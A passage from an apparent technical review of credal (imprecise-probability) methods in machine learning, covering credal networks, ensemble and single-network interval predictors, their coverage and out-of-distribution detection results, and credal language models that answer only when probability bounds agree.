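A common objection to credal networks is that the bounds widen until they are almost uninformative. New information can even make them wider. Cozman and Mauá illustrate this with the old puzzle of three prisoners, one of whom will be executed, each with probability 1/3. The first prisoner asks a guard to name one of the other two who will go free. If the first prisoner is the one to be executed, the guard could name either of the others, and nothing is known about how the guard would choose. Whichever name the guard gives, the first prisoner's probability of execution goes from exactly 1/3 to the interval [0, 1/2].

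This is a serious problem for anyone who expects evidence to reduce uncertainty. But the wide interval follows from the assumptions, because the meaning of the guard's answer depends on how he would choose. If we assume that he would choose at random, the probability is 1/3 again.

Probability intervals can stay informative even in long chains. If we extend the factory network with more variables, each with the same table as B, the interval widens from [0.22, 0.48] to [0.23, 0.54] and then [0.24, 0.58]. It converges to [0.25, 0.67] and never gets wider than that, because each variable passes on only part of the uncertainty in the variable before it.

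Cozman and colleagues tested the objection on a network about burglar alarms in Los Angeles. They put the probability of a burglary between 0.001 and 0.01, that of an earthquake between 0.01 and 0.1, and that of an alarm without either cause at no more than 0.1. They set only a minimum for the probability of an alarm when both occur. The resulting probability of an alarm at a Los Angeles house was between 0.0029 and 0.1179. That interval is narrow in absolute terms, but its upper end is about 40 times its lower end, which would matter to anyone planning how many guards to hire. Given an earthquake, however, the probability was between 0.2007 and 0.2080, because alarms without either cause no longer matter and burglaries are too rare to change the result much.

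Sometimes the algorithm causes the excess width. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025) tests a fast method for chains that assigns probability to sets of values as well as to single values. In the factory example, it gives 0.2 to "faulty", 0.6 to "sound" and the remaining 0.2 to "either". For the undecided part, the lower bound uses the product 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, although the smaller of the two numbers, 0.1, would also be valid. The result for P(B) is [0.214, 0.484] instead of [0.22, 0.48].

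The difference is small here, but it can be large when variables have many values. If an undecided part covers ten values and each has a lower bound of 0.5, the product of those bounds is about 0.001. Sangalli and colleagues proved that the method gives outer bounds when it divides the probability among the sets in a particular way. With another division that matches the same intervals, it gave a lower bound of 0.54, which is invalid because the exact value was 0.52. Exact bounds for chains are easy to compute, so they could measure the excess width, and they concluded that the method's intervals are often too wide to be useful.

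## Credal predictions built from several neural networks

To build a credal set with neural networks, researchers train a few networks, usually between 4 and 20, and use their predictions. The bounds of a credal network come from a search over the distributions in its tables, but a similar search over the weights of a neural network is infeasible. ResNet-18, a small image classifier by current standards, has about 11 million weights, so even two plausible values per weight would allow 2^11,000,000 different networks. No formula is known for the lowest and highest probability of a class across all the networks that fit the training data.

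If every trained network is plausible, the lowest and highest probabilities they predict for a class are inner bounds, because a plausible network that nobody trained might predict a lower or higher one. The methods vary in how they make the networks' predictions differ and how they turn those predictions into a set.

### Taking the range of an ensemble

The simplest method is the credal wrapper, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. It takes the predictions of an existing deep ensemble, or of several draws from a Bayesian neural network, and finds the lowest and highest probability predicted for each class. It returns the interval credal set with these bounds and needs no extra training.

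When a user needs a single distribution, the wrapper provides the intersection probability, which places every class the same fraction β of the way up its interval:

p(k) = lower(k) + β × (upper(k) − lower(k))

β = (1 − sum of the lower bounds) / (sum of the interval widths)

In the three-network example, the lower bounds sum to 0.63 and the widths to 0.72, so β is (1 − 0.63)/0.72 = 0.514. The intersection probability is (0.458, 0.312, 0.230), while the mean is (0.43, 0.307, 0.263). The argument for using the same fraction for every class is that nothing justifies treating their intervals differently. Simpler rules can give invalid results. The midpoints of the three intervals sum to 0.99 instead of 1, and dividing the lower bounds by their sum gives class 1 a probability of 0.571, which is above its upper bound of 0.55.

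Like the intervals it comes from, the intersection probability does not depend on how many networks made each prediction. It is 0.55 in the earlier case, where 99 networks predicted 0.9 and one predicted 0.2.

This caution seems to help on corrupted images. Wang and colleagues tested the wrapper on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The intersection probability was better calibrated than the average, meaning that its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. This is probably because networks are often overconfident on such images, and the intersection probability gives more influence to the ones that disagree.

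For OOD detection, the wrapper's epistemic uncertainty score is the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest. The 2024 tests used an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 to detect images of house numbers as OOD. The wrapper's score reached an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.896 for the ensemble's usual measure of disagreement. But the entropy of the networks' average prediction reached 0.948, and the highest entropy in the credal set reached 0.954, so the credal set improved on the best ordinary score by only 0.006.

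Computing the entropies also takes time, because each input requires an optimisation. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* that this takes up to 0.07 seconds per image for ten classes, or about 23 minutes for 20,000 images. For data with 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues keep the 49 most probable classes and merge the rest into one.

### Discarding the outliers

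Credal ensembling, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, reduces the influence of a single bad network:

1. Compute a representative distribution, such as the mean of the predictions.
2. Sort the networks' predictions by their distance from it.
3. Discard a chosen share of the most distant ones.
4. Take the convex hull of the rest.

In the three-network example, network A is 0.26 from the mean, network C is 0.17 and network B is 0.10. Discarding the farthest prediction removes A, and the triangle shrinks to a line between B and C. The interval for class 3 narrows from [0.05, 0.40] to [0.34, 0.40], because only A gave class 3 a low probability. This is an improvement if A's training failed but a loss if only A detected something important, and the distance from the mean doesn't show which of these happened.

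On ordinary images, the distant predictions are more often wrong. Löhr and colleagues report that accuracy in a 20-member CIFAR-10 ensemble fell from 95.5% for the nearest prediction to 87.2% for the farthest, apparently with members ranked by distance for each image. On unfamiliar images, however, the distant predictions are useful because disagreement signals that an image is unfamiliar. With house numbers as the OOD images, AUROC fell from 0.955 with all 20 predictions to 0.937 with 16 discarded and 0.921 with 18 discarded.

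*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) therefore discards no networks and uses the ordinary convex hull of their predictions. Discarding some networks can still help when the set must be small. For example, *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) kept 12 of 20 networks to balance credal coverage against set size.

### Several priors and architectures

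The wrapper and credal ensembling use whatever disagreement an ensemble happens to have, but Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) create disagreement deliberately in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*. They choose several priors over the weights and several likelihoods, which in practice are different network architectures. In one example, the priors are normal distributions with negative, zero or positive means and a variance of 3 or 7. They then train a Bayesian neural network for each combination of prior and architecture, and take the convex hull of the resulting predictions as the credal set.

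From this set, the method can return the smallest group of classes whose total probability is at least a chosen level under every distribution. In practice, it finds such a group for each network separately and combines them. At a level of 70%, the group for network A in the three-network example is classes 1 and 2, while the group for both B and C is classes 1 and 3, so the combined group contains all three classes. The group for the averaged prediction would be only classes 1 and 2, which have a total probability of 0.737.

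The computation grows with the number of priors times the number of likelihoods, because each pair needs its own Bayesian neural network. Caprio and colleagues consider two to five of each usually enough, but five of each means training 25 Bayesian networks, each of which is harder to train than an ordinary network.

Their theoretical argument for robustness is that the truth is never farther from the nearest distribution in a set than from a member chosen in advance. This is true by the definition of "nearest", as they more or less concede in a footnote. It is equally true of the set of all distributions, so it doesn't show that the credal set is small enough to be useful.

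The image experiments also used less variety than the theory allows. Caprio and colleagues trained four Bayesian networks with the same architecture and priors that differed only in their random seeds. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the credal method's average area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.881, compared with 0.882 for averaging the networks. On corrupted handwritten digits, the areas were 0.788 and 0.762, respectively.

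Two case studies tested the method in control problems. In the first, the networks predicted the paths of simulated racing cars. They were trained on cars that followed the left, centre or right of the track, then tested on cars that followed the optimal racing line. Each method produced regions meant to contain the true position 95% of the time. The averaged ensemble's regions contained the next position 95.0% of the time, and the credal method's 98.8%. For the whole predicted path, the figures were 70% and 88%. The credal regions are unions of the individual networks' regions and therefore broader, so some of the gain in coverage is expected. But the ensemble's 70% is far below the 95% target, so the broader regions were clearly useful for predicting whole paths.

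The second case study simulated an artificial pancreas, which predicts a patient's blood glucose and chooses insulin doses. The training data contained no meals, but the test patients ate. The table gives the reduction in the time that glucose spent at dangerous levels, relative to the averaged ensemble:

| Level of the prediction regions | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with different seeds | −5.8% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
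| Networks with different architectures | −6.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

At the 90% confidence level, the credal method kept patients in danger for longer. Caprio and colleagues conclude that the method is preferable when high confidence is necessary, but its gain at 99% is tiny. The result is stronger evidence for the importance of the confidence level than for that of the credal set.

### Networks that cluster around the best fit

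A more general objection applies to any ensemble whose members all train in the same way. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The probability of heads that best fits these tosses is 0.6, so every successful training run would end at 0.6. The credal set would contain only 0.6, even though the coin may well be fair.

The networks in an ensemble end up with different weights, because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. But training pushes all of them towards the best fit, and Löhr and colleagues argue that their predictions cluster there. They cite Abe and colleagues (2022), who found that ensemble training tends to minimise diversity unless something explicitly encourages it. If so, the spread of an ensemble measures how much the results of good training runs differ, and plausible models may differ much more.

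Their alternative starts by defining which models are plausible. The likelihood L(h) of a model h is the product of the probabilities it gives to the training labels. Its relative likelihood is L(h) divided by the highest likelihood of any model, and h is plausible if this ratio is at least a chosen threshold α. For the coin, α = 0.9 gives an interval of about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes a fair coin. With α = 0.2, the interval widens to 0.32–0.84.

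For neural networks, the method approximates this set as follows:

1. Train one network as well as possible and treat its likelihood as the highest achievable.
2. Choose evenly spaced target levels from α upwards. With five networks and α = 0.6, the targets are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first network supplies the level of 1.
3. Start each additional network with a strong bias towards one class, by adding 100 to that class's score in the last layer. Different networks start with different classes.
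4. Stop training each network when it reaches its target.
5. Take the lowest and highest probability of each class and form the interval credal set.

Ordinary networks begin training with nearly uniform predictions, so the credal set is small before they have learned anything and grows as their predictions diverge. With the biased start, each network initially favours a different class, so the set at first contains nearly all distributions and shrinks as the networks learn.

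The threshold α seems to be looser in the experiments than in the definition. With 50,000 training images, lowering the probability of every correct label by 0.01% would reduce the likelihood of the whole dataset by more than 99%. Yet at α = 0.2, the weakest network classified only 49% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its likelihood on the whole training set can't be close to a fifth of the best network's. The reported accuracies make sense if α applies to the average likelihood per image, which admits far weaker models than the classical definition.

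### Coverage against efficiency

Löhr and colleagues compared the four methods using ensembles of 20 networks and three collections of first-order data: ChaosNLI, with 100 judgments per pair of statements and three classes, CIFAR-10 with its human votes, and QualityMRI, which consists of 310 scans that radiologists rated for image quality. They defined efficiency as 1 minus the average width of the class intervals, so it is 1 for a single distribution and 0 for the set of all distributions. Each cell gives credal coverage, then efficiency:

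| Method | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10 | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 0.453, 0.607 | 0.450, 0.963 | 0.355, 0.608 |
| Credal ensembling, none discarded | 0.298, 0.607 | 0.000, 0.963 | 0.329, 0.611 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.195, 0.648 | 0.331, 0.871 | 0.780, 0.184 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 0.246, 0.757 | 0.498, 0.950 | 0.500, 0.526 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 0.559, 0.488 | 0.634, 0.862 | 0.677, 0.360 |
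| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.851, 0.312 | 0.754, 0.766 | 0.796, 0.261 |

On ChaosNLI, the wrapper is roughly on the curve that the relative-likelihood method traces as α changes. The main advantage of relative likelihood is therefore that a user who needs more coverage can lower α, whereas the wrapper offers one fixed trade-off between coverage and interval width. However, high coverage requires wide intervals. At α = 0.2, the average ChaosNLI interval is 0.69 wide, which is not very informative for a problem with three classes.

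Credal Bayesian deep learning did worse on both measures than relative likelihood with a suitable α on all three datasets. This may not be a fair test of the original method. Löhr and colleagues had no access to its code, so they reimplemented it from the description, and they took one draw from each Bayesian network, where Caprio and colleagues had taken 20. On CIFAR-10, the individual Bayesian networks were about 87% accurate, compared with about 94% for the wrapper's networks.

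The CIFAR-10 column needs some caution for another reason. Credal ensembling has a coverage of exactly zero there, although it differs from the wrapper only in using the convex hull. The networks give every class a probability above zero, and so does any average of their predictions. But with about 50 votes spread over ten classes, nearly every image has a class that nobody chose, so the convex hull can't contain its vote distribution. Strictly, the wrapper's intervals can't either, so its coverage of 0.450 presumably depends on how the test rounds very small probabilities.

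QualityMRI provides even weaker evidence. It has two classes, and the wrapper's networks were right on only 39% to 46% of the test images, which is worse than guessing. Of the three datasets, ChaosNLI probably gives the most useful comparison.

### Why covering the truth spoils novelty detection

The same CIFAR-10 networks then had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from five other collections. Löhr and colleagues used the difference between the highest and lowest entropy as the score for every method. The AUROC values were:

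| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.890 |
| Credal ensembling, none discarded | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.949 | 0.888 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 0.948 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.889 |
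| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 0.862 | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.893 | 0.837 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.698 |

The wrapper, credal ensembling and relative likelihood at α = 1 are within 0.01 of each other on every collection, so an ordinary ensemble is enough to match the best results. The biased starts give no clear improvement.

Lowering α has a much larger effect. Reducing it from 1 to 0.2 raises credal coverage on CIFAR-10 from 0.498 to 0.754, but lowers AUROC against house numbers from 0.948 to 0.582, which is not much better than guessing.

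Widening the set on ordinary images improves coverage but can make OOD detection harder, because detection needs the set to be much wider on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. Suppose well-trained networks give "cat" a probability between 0.97 and 0.99 for a photograph of a cat and between 0.20 and 0.80 for an image of a house number. The widths are 0.02 and 0.60, which clearly separates the two images. Now add a network whose training stopped early, which gives "cat" 0.40 for the photograph and 0.30 for the house number. The widths become 0.59 and 0.60, which barely distinguishes them.

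A credal set's OOD detection and its coverage, meaning how often it contains the truth, are therefore not evidence of each other. Someone who needs both could train the full range of networks but compute the OOD score only from the best-trained ones, which would at least avoid using one value of α for both purposes.

### The cost of variety

Making networks differ takes many networks and some tuning. On ChaosNLI, Löhr and colleagues found that their method's results stabilised at about 20 networks. The initial bias also needs tuning, since small values gave low coverage, while a value of 500 seems to have prevented some networks from reaching their targets. All their experiments took about 750 GPU hours, which is modest for small image classifiers, but almost no one could train 20 copies of a large language model.

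Ensembles that need less computation share most of their weights, which brings back the clustering problem. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes limited diversity as the recurring difficulty with such methods. It cites a 2025 result by Kirsch that nominally independent members of an ensemble of large models can behave like far fewer models because they implicitly share weights. Another remedy is to change the training objective. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this to prepare its networks for shifted data, but the method still requires an ensemble.

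Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, use one trained network instead of an ensemble. They add a constant t to the network's score for one class on every input. The probability of that class rises with t, while the likelihood of the training data falls as t moves away from its best value. The values of t that keep the relative likelihood above α form an interval, and a simple numerical search finds its ends. Adding each of these two values to the class's score on a new input gives the lower and upper probability of the class. Repeating the search for each class gives an interval credal set.

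The method needs only the network's output scores, so it also works for models that would take too much compute to retrain. Hofman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, which matches images with text, and to TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. They report OOD detection competitive with ensembles, using orders of magnitude less compute.

But decalibration removes the disagreement between networks, which can help identify unfamiliar inputs. Suppose t can range from −0.5 to 0.5 for some class. A predicted probability of 0.70 becomes the interval [0.59, 0.79], and 0.99 becomes [0.984, 0.994]. Because the range of t is the same for every input, the interval's width depends only on the original probability. The score can detect an unfamiliar image if the network's prediction is uncertain, but if the network assigns 99% probability to the wrong class, the interval is as narrow as for an ordinary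 image.

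## Single networks trained to output probability intervals

A single network that outputs its own probability interval takes much less compute to run than an ensemble of five or twenty networks, but it has to learn how wide the interval should be. An ensemble gets the width from disagreement between its networks. The width is hard to learn because the training labels don't include it. A photograph labelled "cat" is evidence that "cat" should get a high probability, but it doesn't favour the interval [0.7, 0.9] over [0.79, 0.81].

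### Why labels do not teach a width

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) analyses this problem for evidential networks, which output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a second-order distribution over the class probabilities. The class probabilities have true but unknown values, and standard losses are lowest on average when the predictions equal those values. But the network's uncertainty about the probabilities has no true value for training to target, because it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

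Some evidential networks minimise an ordinary loss averaged over their second-order distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads in 6 of 10 tosses, and the network's distribution over the chance of heads has mean m and variance v. With squared error as the loss, the average per toss is

0.6 × (1 − m)² + 0.4 × m² + v

This loss is lowest at m = 0.6 and v = 0, and its minimum would be in the same place after 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Minimising it therefore leads to complete certainty however few tosses there are. Bengs and colleagues show that convex losses tend to do this. A concave loss is worse, because minimising it here leads to certainty that the coin always lands heads, although it has landed tails four times.

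Intervals have the same problem. Suppose the network predicts an interval [l, u] for the probability of heads, and the loss uses the lowest probability that the interval allows for each observed outcome. The loss is then −log l for a head and −log(1 − u) for a tail, so raising l and lowering u both reduce it until the bounds meet at 0.6. If the loss uses the highest probability instead, the interval [0, 1] always minimizes it. If the loss uses a single distribution from inside the set, the interval's width doesn't affect it, as Caprio and colleagues point out in their work on evidential networks.

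A common remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from a prior. With the logarithmic loss and the right penalty, the best prediction is exactly the Bayesian posterior, which narrows as tosses accumulate, but its width depends on the prior. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers, looks for a loss that would reward a truthful second-order prediction and concludes that there seems to be no meaningful one. The width therefore has to come from something other than the labels, such as a prior.

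### Two outputs per class

*Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), by the group behind the credal wrapper, introduces credal-set networks, which output a lower and an upper probability for each class. A network for ten classes therefore has 20 outputs. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It applies this loss to the upper probabilities on every example, but to the lower probabilities only on the examples with the largest losses, normally half of each batch. Several such networks form a credal deep ensemble.

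Training on the worst half is a way to prepare for a population in which hard cases are more common. In the coin example, a predictor trained on all ten tosses gives heads a probability of 0.6. A separate predictor trained only on the worst half gives 0.5, because at any other value the tosses with the largest losses pull the prediction back towards 0.5. The gap would be the same after 10,000 tosses with 6,000 heads, so it measures sensitivity to one kind of shift in the data rather than a shortage of data.

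The loss has no term that keeps the intervals wide. On any training image, both parts of the loss are lowest when the lower and upper probabilities of the correct class equal 1, so a network flexible enough to fit every training label can shrink its intervals towards point predictions.

Something like this seems to have happened on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* omits credal deep ensembles from one comparison there because their intervals were "too tight" for the entropy calculation to work properly. The same paper tested credal deep ensembles on about 256,000 images of lymph-node tissue, from scanners absent from the training data. Accuracy fell as the ensemble withheld more of its most uncertain answers, so using its uncertainty score to decide which answers to withhold was worse than choosing them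 at random. The paper proposes a competing method, but it has the same lead author as the 2024 paper and used the recommended training setting.

On CIFAR-10, credal deep ensembles work about as well as the credal wrapper. Hofman and colleagues tested both methods with 20 networks each. At distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the credal deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.943, 0.014 below the wrapper, and the two were within 0.01 of each other on four other collections. With ten networks, the credal deep ensemble took 17% longer to train than the wrapper and about as long to run. Training networks to output intervals therefore brings little benefit here. It also makes it harder to learn from human votes, because the lower and upper probabilities don't sum to 1, so the cross-entropy loss requires a single label per image.

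### Intervals in every layer

*CreINNs* (2024) describes credal-set interval neural networks, in which weights and neuron outputs are intervals. If a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1, and the corresponding weights lie in [0.3, 0.5] and [−0.4, −0.2], its output is between 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. The next layer takes [0.2, 0.8] as an input, and the last layer converts intervals of scores into probability intervals.

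Interval arithmetic can exaggerate the uncertainty. If a later neuron subtracts a value in [0.2, 0.8] from itself, the result must be 0, but it gives [−0.6, 0.6] because it treats the two copies as if they could vary separately. The layers therefore give outer bounds on the scores of all networks with weights in the given intervals, whereas an ensemble gives inner bounds.

The labels don't determine how wide the weight intervals should be. If the loss uses the lowest probability that the network gives the correct class, an ordinary network with weights inside the intervals does at least as well as the interval network, because it can't give the correct class less than that lower bound. The loss-minimisation criticism therefore also applies here, unless the designer fixes the widths or adds some other reason to keep them.

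An advantage of these networks is that they accept intervals as inputs, such as a sensor reading known only to within half a degree. They need only one pass per prediction, but each weight requires two numbers, and multiplying two intervals can take four ordinary multiplications. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes their uncertainty estimates as comparable to those of deep ensembles, particularly on smaller datasets, and more efficient to obtain. The paper's experiments exclude them, partly because their computational demands make them hard to scale.

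### Probabilities for sets of classes

*Epistemic Deep Learning*, Shireen Manchingal's 2025 doctoral thesis, develops random-set neural networks, which give probability to sets of classes as well as to single classes. The probability that belongs to a set as a whole is called its mass. Suppose a network assigns 0.4 to class 1, 0.2 to class 3, 0.1 to "class 1 or 2" and 0.3 to "any of the three". The lower probability of a class is its own mass, and the upper probability adds the mass of every larger set that contains it:

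| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower probability | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Upper probability | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Single prediction | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The single prediction divides each set's mass equally among its classes. Ten classes form 1,023 non-empty sets and 100 classes form more than 10³⁰, so the network can't have an output for every set. Manchingal keeps all the single classes and a limited number of larger sets (20, for example), chosen because their classes overlap in a map of the network's features. With ten classes and 20 larger sets, the network has 30 outputs and needs one pass per prediction.

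During training, the target for a set is 1 if it contains the correct class and 0 if it doesn't. A binary loss compares each output with its target, and small penalties discourage invalid masses. For the coin, the best outputs are 0.6 for "heads", 0.4 for "tails" and 1 for "heads or tails". Heads and tails then account for all the probability, so the pair has no mass and the interval shrinks to a point.

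The intervals have width only when the network's outputs for the individual outcomes don't sum to 1. If a network gives "heads" 0.5 and "tails" 0.3, the remaining 0.2 is assigned to the pair, and the interval for heads is [0.5, 0.7]. Such gaps may well be more common on unfamiliar inputs. If so, the width would help detect those inputs, but it still wouldn't measure missing evidence.

The raw masses can also be negative or sum to more than 1. *XU-RS* (2026), which studies random-set language models, describes a correction that replaces negative values with zero, gives any shortfall from 1 to the set of all classes, and divides everything by the total if it is above 1. This makes the width of a class's interval depend on sets that don't contain the class. Suppose the raw values are 0.5 for class 1 and 0.3 for "class 1 or 2". The missing 0.2 goes to the full set, so the interval for class 1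 is [0.5, 1]. If the raw value for class 3 then rises from 0 to 0.6, the total is 1.4 and the interval for class 1 becomes [0.36, 0.57]. Its width falls from 0.5 to 0.21, although the raw values for sets containing class 1 haven't changed.

Manchingal reports that random-set networks are more robust and better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than traditional approaches. It is hard to say how they compare with the other credal methods, because neither Hofman and colleagues nor *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* tests them.

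### Copying an ensemble's intervals

A network can learn interval widths through ordinary supervised training if another source provides them as targets. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) use a deep ensemble as the teacher in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*. They apply the credal wrapper to the ensemble's predictions on each training image and train one network to reproduce the resulting intervals.

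The network has 2C + 1 outputs for C classes: an intersection probability and an interval width for each class, plus the fraction β that locates the intersection probability within the intervals. For the three-network example, the targets are (0.458, 0.312, 0.230) for the probabilities, (0.19, 0.18, 0.35) for the widths and 0.514 for β. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and predicted probabilities plus the squared errors in the widths and in β. The lower bound for class 1 is then 0.458 − 0.514 × 0.19 = 0.36.

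Wang and colleagues trained networks of two designs on CIFAR-10 and tested them against house numbers:

| AUROC | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five, disagreement | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy of the average | 0.915 | 0.949 |
| Distilled network, highest minus lowest entropy | 0.936 | 0.967 |

The single network detects house numbers better than the ensemble it was distilled from, at least with these scores. The comparison doesn't include the ensemble's own credal set, so part of the gain may come from the score and not from distillation. The single network processed the test images in 2.26 seconds, compared with 2.22 seconds for each of the ensemble's five networks. Training takes longer, because the ensemble has to be trained first and an epoch of distillation takes about as long as an epoch for all five of its networks.

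With VGG16, the distilled network was less accurate than the ensemble (92.2% against 93.5%), and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was larger (6.7 percentage points against 1.5). Wang and colleagues also expect problems with 100 or more classes, because most of the teachers' probabilities are then close to zero, which could make the widths hard to learn.

The criticism by Bengs and colleagues doesn't apply directly to distillation, because the student has a target for every interval width. But that target is only the disagreement among the ensemble's members, which cluster around the best fit. The student also learns the teachers' intervals only on training images, so its widths for images of house numbers are extrapolations. Detection showed no consistent trend as the number of teachers grew from 5 to 30.

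### Shifting the scores of a finished network

Decalibration, the method of Hofman and colleagues that adds a constant t to one class's score, doesn't train the width at all. The shift multiplies the odds of that class by eᵗ. Let N_k be the number of training examples in class k, and let p₁, …, p_N be the probabilities that the network gives this class on the N training examples. The method looks for the smallest and largest t that satisfy

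N_k × t − [log(1 − p₁ + p₁eᵗ) + … + log(1 − p_N + p_Neᵗ)] ≥ log α

The left side is the change in the logarithm of the training likelihood, so the condition keeps the relative likelihood at α or above.

Suppose a network is trained on ten photographs. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for five of them, four of which show cats, and 0.2 for the other five, one of which shows a cat. With α = 0.5, t can range from −0.93 to 0.93, which divides or multiplies the odds of "cat" by up to 2.53. If the network gives a new photograph a 0.6 probability of "cat", the odds are 1.5 and can fall to 0.59 or rise to 3.80, so the interval for its probability of "cat" is [0.37, 0.79].

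With 100 training photographs in the same proportions, the interval narrows to [0.53, 0.67]. Intervals from decalibration therefore depend on the amount of data, unlike those from the label-based losses in the coin example. But they also depend on how closely the network fits the data. If the network had given the five cats among ten photographs a probability of 0.99 and the five other animals 0.01, much larger shifts would lower the likelihood only slightly, and the interval for the new photograph would be [0.08, 0.96].

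Hofman and colleagues shift the scores one class at a time. Shifting them all together would allow wider intervals, but finding the lower bounds would no longer be a convex problem. In their tests, training took 2,136 seconds for the single network and 21,363 seconds for an ensemble of ten. Prediction took 1.5 seconds for the single network and 11.4 seconds for the ensemble.

Because no loss trains the width, the loss-minimisation criticism doesn't reach decalibration. The user chooses α instead, and the choice has a large effect on OOD detection. Hofman and colleagues report these AUROC values for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

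| Method | Networks | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decalibration, α = 1 | 1 | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Decalibration, α = 0.8 | 1 | 0.744 | 0.720 | 0.733 |
| Decalibration, α = 0.6 | 1 | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.404 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.940 |
| Credal wrapper | 20 | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.952 |

The score works best at α = 1, where the intervals should be almost points, and is worse than guessing at α = 0.6. For very small shifts, the width is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), so the ranking depends almost entirely on the network's ordinary confidence. Lower values of α improve coverage, as with the relative-likelihood ensembles. On CIFAR-10, decalibration gave a better trade-off than those ensembles when coverage was high.

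The evidential network does better than decalibration on all three collections, which is compatible with the theoretical criticism. Bengs and colleagues show that the training labels do not justify the size of an evidential network's uncertainty, but OOD detection only needs uncertainty to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for ordinary ones.

Caprio and colleagues set the interval width differently, for a single evidential network. Their method also multiplies or divides the odds by a limited factor, but it chooses one factor for all classes by comparing the network's credal sets with those of a larger reference model. The reference can be a set of evidential or Bayesian networks, and the comparison needs no labels. For new inputs from the same population, the procedure limits how far, on average, the single network underestimates the reference's worst-case expected loss. This limit is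 only as useful as the reference model.

Hofman and colleagues give an example in which decalibration missed a confident mistake. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, misclassified an image of a melanoma, and decalibration assigned little uncertainty to the prediction. The general-purpose CLIP, which was less accurate overall, classified the same image correctly with wider intervals. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* develops a predictor based on a *local* relative likelihood, which could make interval width depend more on the input. The predictor's intervals depend on the quality of the network's embeddings, the internal vectors that represent each input, and the paper leaves open how sensitive the intervals are to poor embeddings.

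## Language models that answer only when their probability bounds agree

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so its probability bounds can cover every possible prediction. A language model instead generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model gives "special food" and "special meals" a probability of 0.45 each. If the two mean the same thing, the answer has a probability of 0.9. Bounds on single wordings therefore mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

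Another obstacle is that few people can train many copies of a large model. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) instead train five adapters for each model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen, and each takes about an hour to train on a GPU. The researchers deliberately vary the adapters' sizes, learning rates, modified layers and random resamples of the training data. The credal set is the convex hull of the five predictions, so its width shows how much an answer depends on fine-tuning choices that the data do not determine.

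### From tokens to meanings

The model uses interval dominance to decide what to return. It gives a single answer only if that candidate's lower probability is above every other candidate's upper probability. Otherwise, it returns every candidate whose upper probability is not below any other candidate's lower probability. For multiple-choice questions, the candidates are possible first tokens, so one pass through each adapter is enough.

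This fails easily on open questions. In one example, a passage about Diwali mentions special holiday meals, and the question is what families make for the event. The adapters give the token "special" probabilities from 0.029 to 0.938, and the capitalised "Special" from 0.013 to 0.847, so their predictions differ mostly in whether the word is capitalised. No token has a lower probability above 0.029, and four tokens have upper probabilities above that, so the model can't commit to any of them.

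For open questions, Manchingal and colleagues therefore apply the rule to meanings:

1. The adapters extend up to eight partial answers, one token at a time. The search drops a partial answer if its upper probability is below the lower probability of some finished answer.
2. Finished answers that differ only in capitals, punctuation or articles count as one candidate.
3. Each adapter judges whether two candidates give the same answer to the question. They share a meaning only if all five adapters favour "yes".
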